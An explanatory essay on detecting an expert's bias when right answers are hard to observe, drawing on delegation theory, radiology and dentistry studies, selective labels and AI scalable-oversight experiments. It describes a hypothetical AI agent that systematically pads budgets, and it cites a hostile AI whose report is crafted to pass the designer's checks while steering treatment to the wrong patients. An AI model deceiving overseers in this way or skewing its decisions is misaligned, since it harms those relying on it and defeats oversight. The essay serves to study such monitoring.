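# Measuring and reducing an expert's bias when the right decision cannot be observed

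## The problem of relying on an expert who knows more

People often leave decisions to someone who knows more than they do. A patient follows a doctor's advice on whether to have surgery, a bank lets loan officers approve credit, and companies now let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) write code, manage inboxes and place trades. The expert is the better-informed person or AI that recommends or makes the decision. Economists call the person or organisation that relies on the expert the principal.

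A principal relies on an expert because the expert knows more, but the expert may be biased away from what the principal wants. A doctor may be too fond of operating, a loan officer may be too cautious, and an AI model may have picked up an unintended tendency in training. The more a principal needs the expert's knowledge, the less able they are to identify the right decisions and check the expert's decisions against them. Economists have worked on versions of this problem since the 1970s, and some have recently applied the same tools to AI systems.

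### The standard model

In the model, the state θ is the fact about a case that determines the right action. The expert sees θ and the principal does not. The expert then takes an action a, and the principal's loss is the squared distance between the two, (a − θ)². An action 20 units off produces four times the loss of one 10 units off, and overshooting is as bad as undershooting by the same amount. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply this set-up to AI agents as part of a theory of how to choose rewards and permissions when an agent's aims and abilities are unknown. The AI's own loss is (a − θ − b)², so it picks θ + b if the human leaves it free to choose. They defend the squared loss because it is tractable and penalizes worse errors more, and they acknowledge that the environment is oversimplified.

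Here θ is the right decision, or ground truth, meaning what the principal would choose if they knew everything the expert knows, so it depends on who the principal is. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, point out that many economic choices, such as how much risk to take, have no answer that is correct for everyone. In their model the AI makes the same choice for every user, so it can suit a cautious user and be badly wrong for a bold one. The right decision can also differ from the one that looks best afterwards, because a project may have come in under budget through luck, or spent its whole budget only because the money was available.

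The bias is the systematic part of the gap between the expert's decisions and the right ones. Why the gap exists does not matter for the definition; a selfish motive, a bad habit and a skewed set of training data all count. Experts also make scattered mistakes, which fall on both sides and average out to zero. Write the expert's action as a = θ + b + e, where e is the scattered mistake and σ its standard deviation (its spread, for short). The average loss is then

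average of (b + e)² = b² + 2b × (average of e) + average of e² = b² + σ².

The middle term drops out because e averages zero. The same algebra works for a principal who decides alone. If their own estimates are off by m on average, with a spread of s, their loss is m² + s². So the principal should rely on the expert when

b² + σ² < m² + s²,

that is, when the expert's mean squared departure from the right decision is smaller than the principal's own mean squared error. He and colleagues arrive at much the same comparison. Their user weighs the AI's expected squared bias against the error left in the user's own reading of the problem, plus the effort of reading it, and on a hard enough problem the AI comes out ahead in spite of its bias.

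The expert's information advantage is how much better the expert judges a case than the principal does. The principal can judge routine cases well, but the advantage is large in hard cases.

### An AI agent that sets budgets

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to set project budgets. The AI's budgets are too high by 8 on average, with a spread of 12 (all figures are in thousands of dollars). The principal can also estimate budgets without help. On routine projects, those estimates are right on average, with a spread of 10. On novel projects, of a kind the company has never run, the estimates are too low by 15 on average, with a spread of 60, and the principal does not know that they tend to be too low.

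| Who sets the budget | Average error | Spread | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | +8 | 12 | 64 + 144 = 208 |
| Principal, routine projects | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Principal, novel projects | −15 | 60 | 225 + 3,600 = 3,825 |

Under this rule, the principal should keep the routine projects (100 against 208) and delegate the novel ones (208 against 3,825). The principal therefore delegates exactly the cases they cannot check. Their own estimate on a novel project is typically off by about 60, so they would not notice an excess of 8.

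Delegating is also right by a very wide margin, but that does not make the AI's bias harmless. With its spread held at 12, the AI's bias on novel projects could rise to about 61 before the principal did better alone, since 61² + 12² is roughly 3,825. Over a hundred novel projects, a bias of 8 adds up to $800,000 of excess budget. The scattered mistakes mostly cancel. If they are independent, their total over the same projects is typically around $120,000 in either direction.

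Not knowing about the 15 doesn't change their choice of who decides, because they would put their own loss at 3,600 instead of 3,825 and still delegate. It does cause harm if they judge the AI's estimates against their own, which are off in one direction.

For simplicity, the example gives the AI a bias of 8 on every project, but a real expert's bias may change with the case. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) models a bias of the form b₀ + βθ, which grows with the state θ when β is positive. Suppose the AI overshoots by 2 on small projects and by 14 on large ones, with equal numbers of each. The average bias is still 8 and the total loss can still be 208, but 36 of the 144 that looked like scattered error is now bias. An average taken over small projects alone would also be wrong for large ones.

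### Taking advice, or handing over the decision

Besides trusting the expert or doing the work themselves, the principal can ask for a recommendation and then decide. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how a better-informed sender advises a receiver whose aims differ somewhat. The sender cannot credibly report exact figures, because they would shade any figure the receiver took at face value, and a receiver who expects shading discounts what they hear. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the state falls in. For example, a budget adviser that always favours a bit more money could credibly convey "small project" or "large project", but little more detail than that. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sets of preferences become more alike.

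Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980) and related work study the alternative of handing over the decision but limiting it. The principal names a set of permitted actions and the expert picks one. For an expert that leans high, the natural limit is a cap. Bergemann and colleagues give a formula for the best cap when the state is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the AI's bias is certain to be 0.1, their formulas give a best cap of 0.9, which lowers the expected loss from 0.0100 to about 0.0087. The gain is modest because the cap binds only near the top of the range, and everywhere below that the AI still adds its 0.1.

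Dessein (2002) found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. This is the budget rule in another form, with the 60 outweighing the 8. He also found that keeping a right of veto usually lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme, so requiring human sign-off as a safeguard can leave the principal worse off.

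For yes-or-no decisions the rule is slightly different, because a bias matters only when it changes the answer. Say a bank would lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 60%, and its loan officer only above 70%. They disagree only about applicants between the two figures. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves that a principal in this position strictly gains from delegating if and only if the agent's private information can push the estimate to either side of that range. Information that moves an applicant from 62% to 68% doesn't help the bank, since the officer turns the applicant down either way.

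### When the principal does not know the bias

All of this theory is easier to apply if the principal knows b. Xu assumes that they do, and leaves estimating an agent's bias and information separately to future work. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call this assumption unrealistic for AI systems and treat both the AI's values and its accuracy as uncertain. They find that a principal needs near-perfect agreement with the AI to hand over every kind of decision, but that handing over a particular kind can be sensible even with a good deal of disagreement. A principal who doesn't know the bias can therefore still delegate novel budgets if they are confident that it is below about 61, which is much easier to establish than whether it is 8 or 0.

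The principal can sometimes catch a lie by checking the expert's report against known facts, but a careful liar can pass this check. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which a designer knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. The designer gives an AI a new attribute that splits the patients 40 to 60 and asks how it relates to need. Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An honest report is then worth 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI instead reports that two-thirds of the larger group and none of the smaller group need treatment. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with everything the designer knows. The designer treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

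That is a worst case, in which the AI knows everything and aims to do harm. On novel projects, a constant excess of 8 can go unnoticed even without such knowledge or intent, because the principal knows so few facts that could contradict it.

People may also be too ready to assume that an expert has no bias. He and colleagues had subjects make choices about risk, delay, sharing and strategy, and then predict what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem the average prediction was substantially closer to the average human choice than to the model's actual choice. Subjects also tended to expect the model to choose as they had, and experience with such systems did not make their predictions more accurate. He and colleagues allow that newer models may behave more as people expect, but they think the tendency to assume that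 an AI shares one's own tastes will last longer, because it does not depend on how good the model is.

In the budget example, mistakenly assuming that the AI is unbiased does not change the division of work, but it removes the reason to look for bias. In closer cases, it changes who decides. A principal whose estimates have a spread of 13 has a loss of 169. If they make this mistake, they calculate the AI's loss as 144 and delegate, but its true loss is 208.

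### Changing the bias

Classic delegation theory treats the expert's bias as fixed and studies how to delegate despite it. In practice, employers spend money on training, company culture and internal controls to reduce bias. Ozbek (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management*, adds such spending to the theory by letting the principal shift the agent's preferences, at a cost, between two fixed extremes. With only two possible actions, the principal should either do nothing or do just enough to change the decision. Partial correction does help when the decision is an amount, such as a budget. For example, reducing the bias from 8 to 5 cuts the loss it causes from 64 to 25.

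When the expert is an AI model, the principal or the company that built the model can try to reduce its bias directly through further training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests this kind of training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers picked two target attitudes to risk, each a formula that scores an option by its average payoff minus a chosen penalty for its risk. For each pair of options in the training data, they calculated how strongly the formula favoured one over the other and trained the model to choose with matching odds. On pairs it had not seen in training, the model's choices matched the target preferences with high precision. This is good evidence that training can give a model a specified preference. But the training relied on a formula that supplied the right answer to every question, and nobody has such a formula for the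 budget of a novel project.

Training can also leave the principal less sure of the AI's bias. Bergemann and colleagues model a training method as producing a range of possible biases, with an average and a spread. The spread is the human's uncertainty about the bias, which differs from the AI's mistakes that vary from project to project, but when the AI has full discretion, both are squared in the expected loss. Suppose a new method would halve the budget agent's expected bias from 8 to 4 but leave the company uncertain about the true figure, with a standard deviation of about 7. The expected loss from the bias would go from 64 to 16 + 49 = 65, so the company would gain nothing by paying for the training.

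The company therefore needs to know whether it can detect the budget agent's bias of 8 on projects where the company's own estimates miss by 60. If it can, it also needs to know whether training will remove the bias on those projects.

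## Separate the expert's bias from its knowledge

Suppose the company has a complete file of the AI agent's budgets on novel projects and nothing else to go on. Each budget is the right figure plus the bias plus a scattered mistake, a = θ + b + e. Now pick any number c, add it to every right figure and take it off the bias:

(θ + c) + (b − c) + e = θ + b + e.

If the AI's bias were higher and every project's need were lower by the same amount, the budgets in the file would be the same. Budgets of 308, 508 and 708 could come from an AI that adds 8 and projects that needed 300, 500 and 700, from an unbiased AI and projects that needed 308, 508 and 708, or from an AI that cuts 12 and projects that needed 320, 520 and 720. A longer file doesn't help, because the same shift would leave a million budgets unchanged. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the bias, meaning that several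 values of it fit any possible record equally well.

The argument also covers a bias that grows with the project, such as the b₀ + βθ of the previous section. The budget is then b₀ + (1 + β)θ + e, which is what an unbiased AI would set if the projects really needed b₀ + (1 + β)θ. So we cannot tell from the file whether the AI pads large projects or the company's large projects are expensive. If the bias is constant, the difference between two budgets does reflect the difference between what the two projects need, apart from scattered mistakes, but we still cannot tell how much either project needs.

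To measure the size of the AI's bias, the company needs outside information about the right budgets, but it only needs their average, not the right budget for any single project. If it knew that the hundred projects in the file needed 500 each on average, and the AI's budgets averaged 508, it could estimate a constant bias of 8, with a margin of error of a little over 1 from the AI's scattered mistakes.

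In practice, a company is more likely to know the average need for a type of project than for the particular hundred projects in the file. If needs vary from project to project with a standard deviation of 150, the average for a batch of a hundred will typically differ from the usual average by about 15, which is enough to hide a bias of 8. The known average must also reflect what projects actually needed, so past spending is unsuitable if earlier managers spent whatever they had.

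Knowing the average decision also reveals only the average bias. An AI that adds 58 to half the projects and subtracts 42 from the other half is also 8 too high on average. The hostile AI in Fudenberg and Liang's treatment example matched a known average perfectly while directing treatment to exactly the wrong patients.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

For projects of a kind it has never run, the company has no known average. It does have its own estimates, so it can act as checker, meaning whoever judges the expert's decisions. Write the company's estimate of a project as θ + m + u, where m is the checker's average error and u is the part that varies from project to project. Subtracting it from the AI's budget gives

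(θ + b + e) − (θ + m + u) = (b − m) + (e − u).

The comparison is attractive because the right figure cancels out. Over many projects, e and u average to zero, leaving b − m. On novel projects, the AI's bias is 8 and the company's average error is −15, so the average difference approaches 8 − (−15) = 23.

The table shows where the average difference will usually fall (within two standard errors). It uses the spreads of 12 and 60 from the budget example and assumes that the two sets of mistakes are independent. For contrast, the last column assumes that the company's estimates were right on average.

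| Novel projects compared | Company's estimates 15 too low | Company's estimates right on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 to 35 | −4 to 20 |
| 1,000 | 19 to 27 | 4 to 12 |
| 10,000 | 22 to 24 | 7 to 9 |

The company typically misses by 60 on a single novel project, so it needs many projects to detect a bias of 8. Its average error of 15 is the bigger obstacle, because collecting more projects makes the company more certain of a wrong number. With a hundred projects, the usual range excludes the true bias. If the company then cut every budget by 23, it would turn an excess of 8 into a shortfall of 15.

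The same comparison works well on routine projects. The company's estimates for these projects have no average error and a spread of 10, so a hundred comparisons would give an estimated bias of 8, give or take about 3.

Whether errors count as scattered depends on where they come from. If the company prices all its novel projects from one outdated list of supplier rates, the estimates err together, and the shared part of the error behaves like an average error for as long as the list stays in use. Even if only one-twentieth of the variance in its errors came from such a source, the company's average over any number of projects would still typically miss by about 13 (60 × √0.05).

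A company that can put a limit on its own average error, m, can also limit the range of the AI's bias, which equals the measured difference plus m, or 23 + m. If the company is sure that its novel estimates are off by no more than 20 on average in either direction, the bias lies between 3 and 43, so the AI budgets too high. If the limit is 30, the bias lies between −7 and 53, and the company can't tell whether the AI budgets too high or too low. Both ranges stay below 61, the bias at which the company would do better to set the budgets itself, so it can safely keep delegating without knowing how much to correct.

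### Bias that varies with the kind of case

We can measure the bias on routine projects, where the checker is good, but nothing in the data supports assuming that it is the same on novel ones. The two are equal in the budget example only because we constructed it that way. The shifting argument can be applied to the novel projects alone. If we raise the right figures for all of them by 30 and lower the AI's bias on them by 30, the file and every measurement on routine projects stay the same. Without a further assumption, a bias of 8 on routine projects is therefore compatible with any bias on novel ones.

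One such assumption is a limit on how fast the bias can change as projects become less familiar. Say the company scores projects for novelty from 0 (routine) to 10 (nothing like it before), and write b(x) for the bias at score x. If the bias can change by at most L for each point of novelty, then

b(0) − L·x ≤ b(x) ≤ b(0) + L·x.

With a measured bias of 8 on routine projects and L = 2, the bias lies between 4 and 12 at novelty 2, between −2 and 18 at novelty 5, and between −12 and 28 at novelty 10. The range widens in proportion to the distance from the cases the company can check, and any uncertainty in the routine measurement extends it at both ends.

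A second measured point narrows the range. If the company measures a bias of 11 at novelty 3, the bias at novelty 10 lies between −3 and 25, a slightly narrower range than before. Measurements on both sides of the case help more. If the company knew that the bias was 8 at novelty 0 and 12 at novelty 10, the bias at novelty 5 would lie between 2 and 18. The range is widest for the most novel projects, because there is nothing beyond them to measure.

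The measurements can show that a proposed limit L is too small. For example, a rise from 8 to 11 over three points rules out any L under 1. But they can't show that a limit is large enough, because the bias may change faster at higher novelty. A company with no firm view on L can instead calculate how fast the bias would have to grow to change its decision. To get from the 11 measured at novelty 3 to 61 at novelty 10, the bias would have to rise by about 7.1 per point, roughly seven times the rate between the two measured points. That is a fairly comfortable margin for delegating, though the calculation does little to establish whether the bias on novel projects is 0 or 20.

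With the same data, stronger assumptions give a narrower range of estimates. If the bias changes with project size along a straight line, two measurements at different sizes determine the bias at every size. The AI overshoots by 2 on small projects and 14 on large ones. If small means 100 and large means 500, a straight line gives a bias of 29 on a project of 1,000. If the company assumes only that the bias changes by at most 5 for each extra 100 of project size, the bias at 1,000 could be anywhere between −11 and 39.

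A limit on how fast the bias can change is least believable when the expert can tell which cases someone will check. A loan officer who knows that head office reviews only loans below a certain size has a reason to behave differently just above it. The officer's bias can then jump at the size where the measurements stop, which would break a limit that holds for experts whose bias changes gradually.

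### Bias and lack of skill

In the budget example, the AI's bias is easy to tell apart from its scattered mistakes once the right answers are known, because the mistakes average out. The two are harder to separate for yes-or-no decisions, because a less accurate expert may have good reason to say yes more often. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, study this problem in radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. They use "skill" for the accuracy of a radiologist's reading and "preferences" for the weight she gives to missing a sick patient compared with diagnosing pneumonia in a healthy one. A radiologist is biased in the sense used here if that weight differs from what her patients or employer would want.

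Much of the earlier research on differences between experts' decisions assumed that experts differ only in their preferences. Under that assumption, a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia in 12% of patients when her colleagues diagnose it in 9% is just more cautious, and a guideline should bring her rate closer to theirs.

The X-rays were taken in emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015. The published study covers more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases, according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows.

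Departments usually give an X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call. Among patients who arrive at the same place and at similar times, the choice of radiologist is therefore close to random, so each radiologist should see about the same share of sick patients. Chan and colleagues tested this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient received a diagnosis, but only weakly predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed often.

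The other is that some missed diagnoses are discovered later. People with untreated pneumonia tend to get worse and come back, so the study counts a miss when a patient who went home undiagnosed is diagnosed with pneumonia within the next ten days. For patients who received antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell afterwards whether they had pneumonia, so the study can count each radiologist's misses but not her false alarms.

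That is enough to test whether all radiologists have the same skill. Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled and one of them diagnoses three more patients in every hundred. Each extra patient is either sick, which removes one miss, or healthy, which leaves the number of misses unchanged. On average, she should have between zero and three fewer misses per hundred patients. In general, among equally skilled radiologists, each extra percentage point of diagnoses should lower the miss rate by between 0 and 1 point.

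Instead, the miss rate rose by about 0.29 percentage points for each extra percentage point in the diagnosis rate across radiologists, with a standard error of 0.03. Patients whose radiologist happened to diagnose pneumonia more often were more likely to go home with untreated pneumonia.

Sicker patients could produce the same pattern if they tended to go to certain radiologists, who would then have more diagnoses and more misses at any level of skill. The full sample shows some sign of this, since misses predicted from patients' characteristics alone rose by about 0.10 points for each extra point of diagnoses. But in the 44 hospital stations where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, predicted misses rose by only 0.02 points and actual misses by 0.34, so uneven assignment is not a good explanation.

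The same reasoning lets a principal rank some pairs of experts. Chan and colleagues conclude that radiologist B is less skilled than radiologist A if B has both more diagnoses and more misses. B is also less skilled if she diagnoses no more patients than A and her extra misses exceed the gap in diagnoses. For example, if A diagnoses 9% and misses 0.5% while B diagnoses 8% and misses 2%, A's one extra point of diagnoses cannot account for 1.5 points fewer misses. But if A diagnoses 9% and misses 1% while B diagnoses 12% and misses 0.5%, the two could be equally skilled with different thresholds, so the rule cannot rank them. The rule also assumes that one of any two radiologists is better in every respect, so it would not apply if one were better at recognising the sick and the other at clearing the healthy.

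Counting false alarms also requires the true share of sick patients, which is another form of the known average from the start of the section. Suppose a radiologist diagnoses 8% of patients and misses 1%. If 5.1% of all patients are sick, she correctly diagnosed 4.1% and gave the other 3.9% a false alarm. But nobody knows the true share. The record limits it to between 1.5% and about 7%, because a radiologist who diagnoses few patients must have at least as many sick patients as she missed, and at most as many as she missed and diagnosed combined. At 1.5%, the radiologist in the example would have given false alarms to 7.5% of patients, and at 7%, to 2%. The 5.1% is Chan and colleagues' estimate, which relies on a model.

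### How the model tells skill from threshold

In the model each patient has a position on a scale of illness, and those above a cutoff k have pneumonia. The radiologist sees a blurred version of that position. Her skill α is the correlation between what she sees and the truth, so 1 would be perfect sight and 0 pure guesswork. She diagnoses pneumonia when what she sees is above her threshold τ. If a miss is β times as bad as a false alarm in her eyes, the best threshold for her is

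τ = [k − √(1 − α²) · z] / α,

where z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share β/(1 + β) below it. In plainer terms, she diagnoses whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + β). The average radiologist in the study treats a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, so she diagnoses at about a 13% chance.

The formula shows why a diagnosis rate on its own is such poor evidence of bias. Take three radiologists with exactly the same preferences, each with the average weight of 6.71, and let 5.1% of patients be sick. Give them the skill of the weakest tenth, the average and the strongest tenth of radiologists in the study. The model then implies roughly these rates:

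| Skill (α) | Patients diagnosed | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 11.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.85 | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.93 | 9.5% | 0.5% |

The first radiologist wants the same outcomes as the others, but she reads scans less accurately. She therefore diagnoses more patients when she is unsure, and still misses more of the sick ones. A manager who looked only at diagnosis rates would mistake her lower skill for excessive caution.

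Running the model in reverse recovers an expert's skill and threshold from their diagnosis rate and miss rate. More skill means fewer misses at any given diagnosis rate, so each pair of rates fits only one combination of skill and threshold. The diagnosis rate alone isn't enough to determine both. Skill and threshold together then give the weight β.

Chan and colleagues then estimated that if all radiologists had average skill, variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. If they all had average preferences instead, variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 29%, with no significant effect on misses.

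A principal who mistakes low skill for bias and tries to correct it can do harm. In their simulations, a single threshold for all radiologists left patients worse off than the existing mix of thresholds, because it reduced false alarms but increased misses, which do more harm. Adjusting the threshold to each radiologist's skill helped a little, and improving skill helped far more. Pairing radiologists to combine their readings closed about 35% of the gap to perfect diagnosis, on the optimistic assumption that the two make independent mistakes.

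The finding that skill differs requires little more than near-random assignment and a reasonably accurate count of misses. The count is imperfect, since a patient may go to a hospital outside the system or develop pneumonia only after the X-ray, but the main results held up when the researchers looked only at heavy users of the system or only at misses that led to a hospital stay. The exact figures for skill and preferences also depend on the assumption that the signals follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the data give only the partial ranking. Between May and September 2021, the study's abstract changed from saying that skill and preferences "may be identified" to saying "partially identified".

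The model also assumes that radiologists know how accurate they are. A radiologist who overestimates her accuracy will set the wrong threshold, and her mistake will look like an unusual preference. This is acceptable when measuring bias, which includes any systematic departure, whatever its cause. But it matters when choosing a remedy, because telling her how accurate she is might be enough.

An expert's skill may depend on what she cares about. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, a paper on the similar problem of comparing judges, describes a model in which decision-makers can work harder to reduce their errors. In that model, the radiologists' pattern can appear among equally talented people who differ only in how much they mind being wrong. The data are consistent with this, since the more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports. Better training would do little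 for an expert who is inaccurate because she doesn't much mind being wrong.

The study also doesn't show whether radiologists as a group are biased. It estimates that the middle 80% of them treat a miss as between 5.6 and 7.9 times as bad as a false alarm, but it has no independent measure of the right weight. For the main simulations, the researchers set society's weight at the average radiologist's, 6.71, according to *The role of diagnostic skill*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the research. If patients would choose 3, nearly every radiologist in the study is too quick to diagnose, and the observed diagnoses and misses would fit that equally well. So the method can show which radiologists are more biased toward diagnosing than others, but measuring the bias they share requires outside information, as it did with the budgets.

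The company's evidence is similarly one-sided, because a project with too small a budget visibly runs out of money, while one with too large a budget may just spend it all. If the AI's scattered mistakes follow a bell curve, a bias of 8 toward generous budgets with a spread of 12 will leave about 25% of projects short, compared with 50% for an unbiased AI. But a bias of 40 with a spread of 60 also leaves 25% short, because that share depends only on the ratio of bias to spread. A low rate of shortfalls could therefore come from an AI that is slightly generous and accurate or from one that is very generous and erratic.

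The company could tell the two cases apart by the size of the shortfalls. Projects that run short would be short by about 7 on average in the accurate case and about 36 in the erratic one. So the company could estimate a bias it never observes directly, as long as the bell curve is right, the bias is the same across projects, and projects that run out of money really needed more.

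## Find the right answer for a sample of hard cases

If the company knew the right budgets for a few dozen randomly chosen novel projects, it could subtract them from the AI's budgets and average the differences. That average would estimate the AI's bias on novel projects without assuming a bell curve or a limit on how fast the bias changes. But the right answers to hard cases take a lot of work to find, and each method of finding them misses something.

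### Wait for the outcome

Some decisions can be checked later against their outcomes. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the bank decided correctly. If the bank requires a 60% chance of repayment, it is right to approve a loan with an 80% chance, but such loans still default one time in five. Most of this noise averages out over several hundred loans.

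The harder problem is that the bank learns only how the loans it made turned out. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example was bail, where the court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, so a study that uses only the tested patients can misjudge how accurate a diagnosis is. The pneumonia study had a similar gap because the researchers could count misses but not false alarms.

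In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls running into this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the loan officers approve 600 of them. The AI would have approved 650, including 550 whom the officers also approved and 100 whom they turned down. The lender can look up the 550 and finds, say, 40 defaults, but it has no repayment records for the other 100 because they never got loans. The AI's default rate is about 6% if all 100 would have repaid and about 22% if none would have. Another year of the same kind of records would not narrow that range.

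The bank can calculate how much this gap matters. Suppose it counts a loan to someone who defaults as a loss of 1, and the refusal of someone who would have repaid as a loss of 0.5. If all 100 disputed applicants would have defaulted, the AI loses 1 on each and the officers lose nothing. If all would have repaid, the officers lose 0.5 on each and the AI loses nothing. The AI's loss minus the officers' therefore lies between −0.5 and 1 per disputed applicant, a range 1.5 wide, or 0.15 when averaged over all 1,000 applicants. D'Amour gives a general formula for this width, which depends only on how often the AI would say yes where the officers said no, and on how the bank weighs the two mistakes.

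The bank can't safely assume that the 100 would have repaid at the same rate as similar people whom the officers approved, because the officers may have refused them for reasons that aren't in the file, such as an evasive interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the case where the decision-maker sees more than the record contains, and offers only partial answers unless the analyst adds assumptions. There may also be no similar approved applicants to compare them with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of an observed outcome, and applicants whom every officer refuses have none.

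A randomised trial fills part of the gap. D'Amour's article is a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied trials in which people make every decision but only some of them have an AI's advice. Say the officers handle one random thousand applicants alone and another with advice:

| | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Officers with AI advice | 620 | 570 | 50 |

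Nobody knows how many good borrowers the officers refused in either group. But random assignment gave both groups about the same number of good borrowers, so if the advised officers approved 30 more of them, they also refused about 30 fewer. Apart from chance, the advice prevented 10 defaults and 30 wrong refusals. This assumes that whether a borrower repays depends only on getting the loan, not on how the officer decided.

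The trial compares two ways of deciding that were both in use. It doesn't measure how far either is from the right decisions, and for an AI deciding alone it gives only a range, though a narrower one than the officers' ordinary records would. To remove this uncertainty completely, the bank would have to lend to a random selection of the people it normally refuses and accept the defaults. A bank can afford this on a small scale, but a judge can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment.

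The company is worse off than the bank. It can see how a project went with the budget it had, but not how the same project would have gone with 20 less. The company could cut a random sample of the AI's budgets and see which projects ran short, but measuring the bias this way would damage some projects.

### Plant a case with a known answer

A principal can avoid waiting by giving the expert a case whose answer is already known. Economists have done this with undercover clients in markets for car repairs, taxi rides and computer repairs. These are credence goods, services that buyers often can't judge even after buying them.

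In 2016, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017, *Health Services as Credence Goods*) sent one patient to 180 dentists drawn at random from the 865 in the canton of Zurich. He was a man in his twenties whose decay between two teeth had not gone past the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against a filling for this, and four reference dentists examined him independently and agreed that he should not have one. He brought the same X-ray to every visit and asked for a diagnosis, a recommendation and a cost estimate. The reference dentists checked his mouth again after 30, 60, 120 and 180 visits.

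Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. With a sample of this size, the true rate among the canton's dentists is probably between 21% and 34%. The recommendations ranged from one to six fillings and covered at least 13 different teeth, and their average estimated cost was 535 Swiss francs (about $550).

The 28% could include honest mistakes as well as bias. This patient didn't need a filling, so the only possible mistake about fillings was to recommend one. Some of the fifty dentists who did so could have misread the X-ray, while others read it correctly but wanted the money. To tell them apart, the researchers would also have had to test dentists with patients who did need a filling. They ruled that out because it would have meant leaving a real patient untreated for the length of the study.

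They do have some evidence that poor reading was not the only cause. The patient wore a good suit and an expensive watch on half the visits, and cheap clothes and an old backpack on the other half. On half the visits in each outfit, he also said he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions.

| Dentists who recommended a filling | Ordinary visit | Mentioned the website |
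|---|---|---|
| Cheap clothes | 17 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Good suit | 9 of 45 | 12 of 45 |

Whether a dentist misreads an X-ray shouldn't depend on the patient's clothes. But the difference between the outfits on ordinary visits was only eight dentists, and it disappeared when he mentioned the website, so I wouldn't give it much weight. Dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment within about 6 working days on average, compared with about 10 for the others. They may have been trying to fill empty appointments, but it could also be that poor diagnosticians attract fewer patients, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out diagnostic error.

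Studying this one case took a lot of work. The researchers sent more than 6,000 emails to find a suitable patient, trained him with a script and five practice visits, and paid 16,671 francs in examination fees. They chose a case that was easy for a dentist, to leave little room for honest error. They learned how often dentists recommend a needless filling in a simple case, but much less about how dentists handle difficult ones. Since the patient saw each dentist once, the data can't show whether about a quarter of dentists always overtreat such a patient or all of them do so about a quarter of the time.

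Planted cases are easier to arrange when the right answer is the same for every client. Gottschalk and colleagues describe earlier experiments in Chinese hospitals, where trained students all reported the same flu-like symptoms, so no reference panel had to examine them first. Doctors prescribed antibiotics on 64% of visits, but on only 39% when the student signalled that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use.

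The company could mix the AI's new projects with old ones whose needs it has since worked out, as long as the AI doesn't recognise the old ones as tests. This works for the kinds of project the company has run before. For novel projects, the company needs someone else who knows the right answer.

### Pay for a better checker

A project that is novel to the company may be routine for a firm that has run ten like it. The company could pay that firm to work out the right budget for each project in a random sample of its novel projects. If the firm instead chose the projects it found easiest to price, it would measure the AI's bias only on those.

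AI researchers have also used stronger checkers to test whether weaker checkers can manage without them. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version run at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers choose a task that an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who mark the results only at the end. The ordinary people are in the position of a principal with a hard case, and the specialists supply the right answer, which the principal would normally lack.

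Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using questions with known answers instead of live specialists. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to read a story, but they could question the model as much as they liked in that time. The results cover four people on each task and 100 questions per condition.

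| Answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Specialists or careful readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

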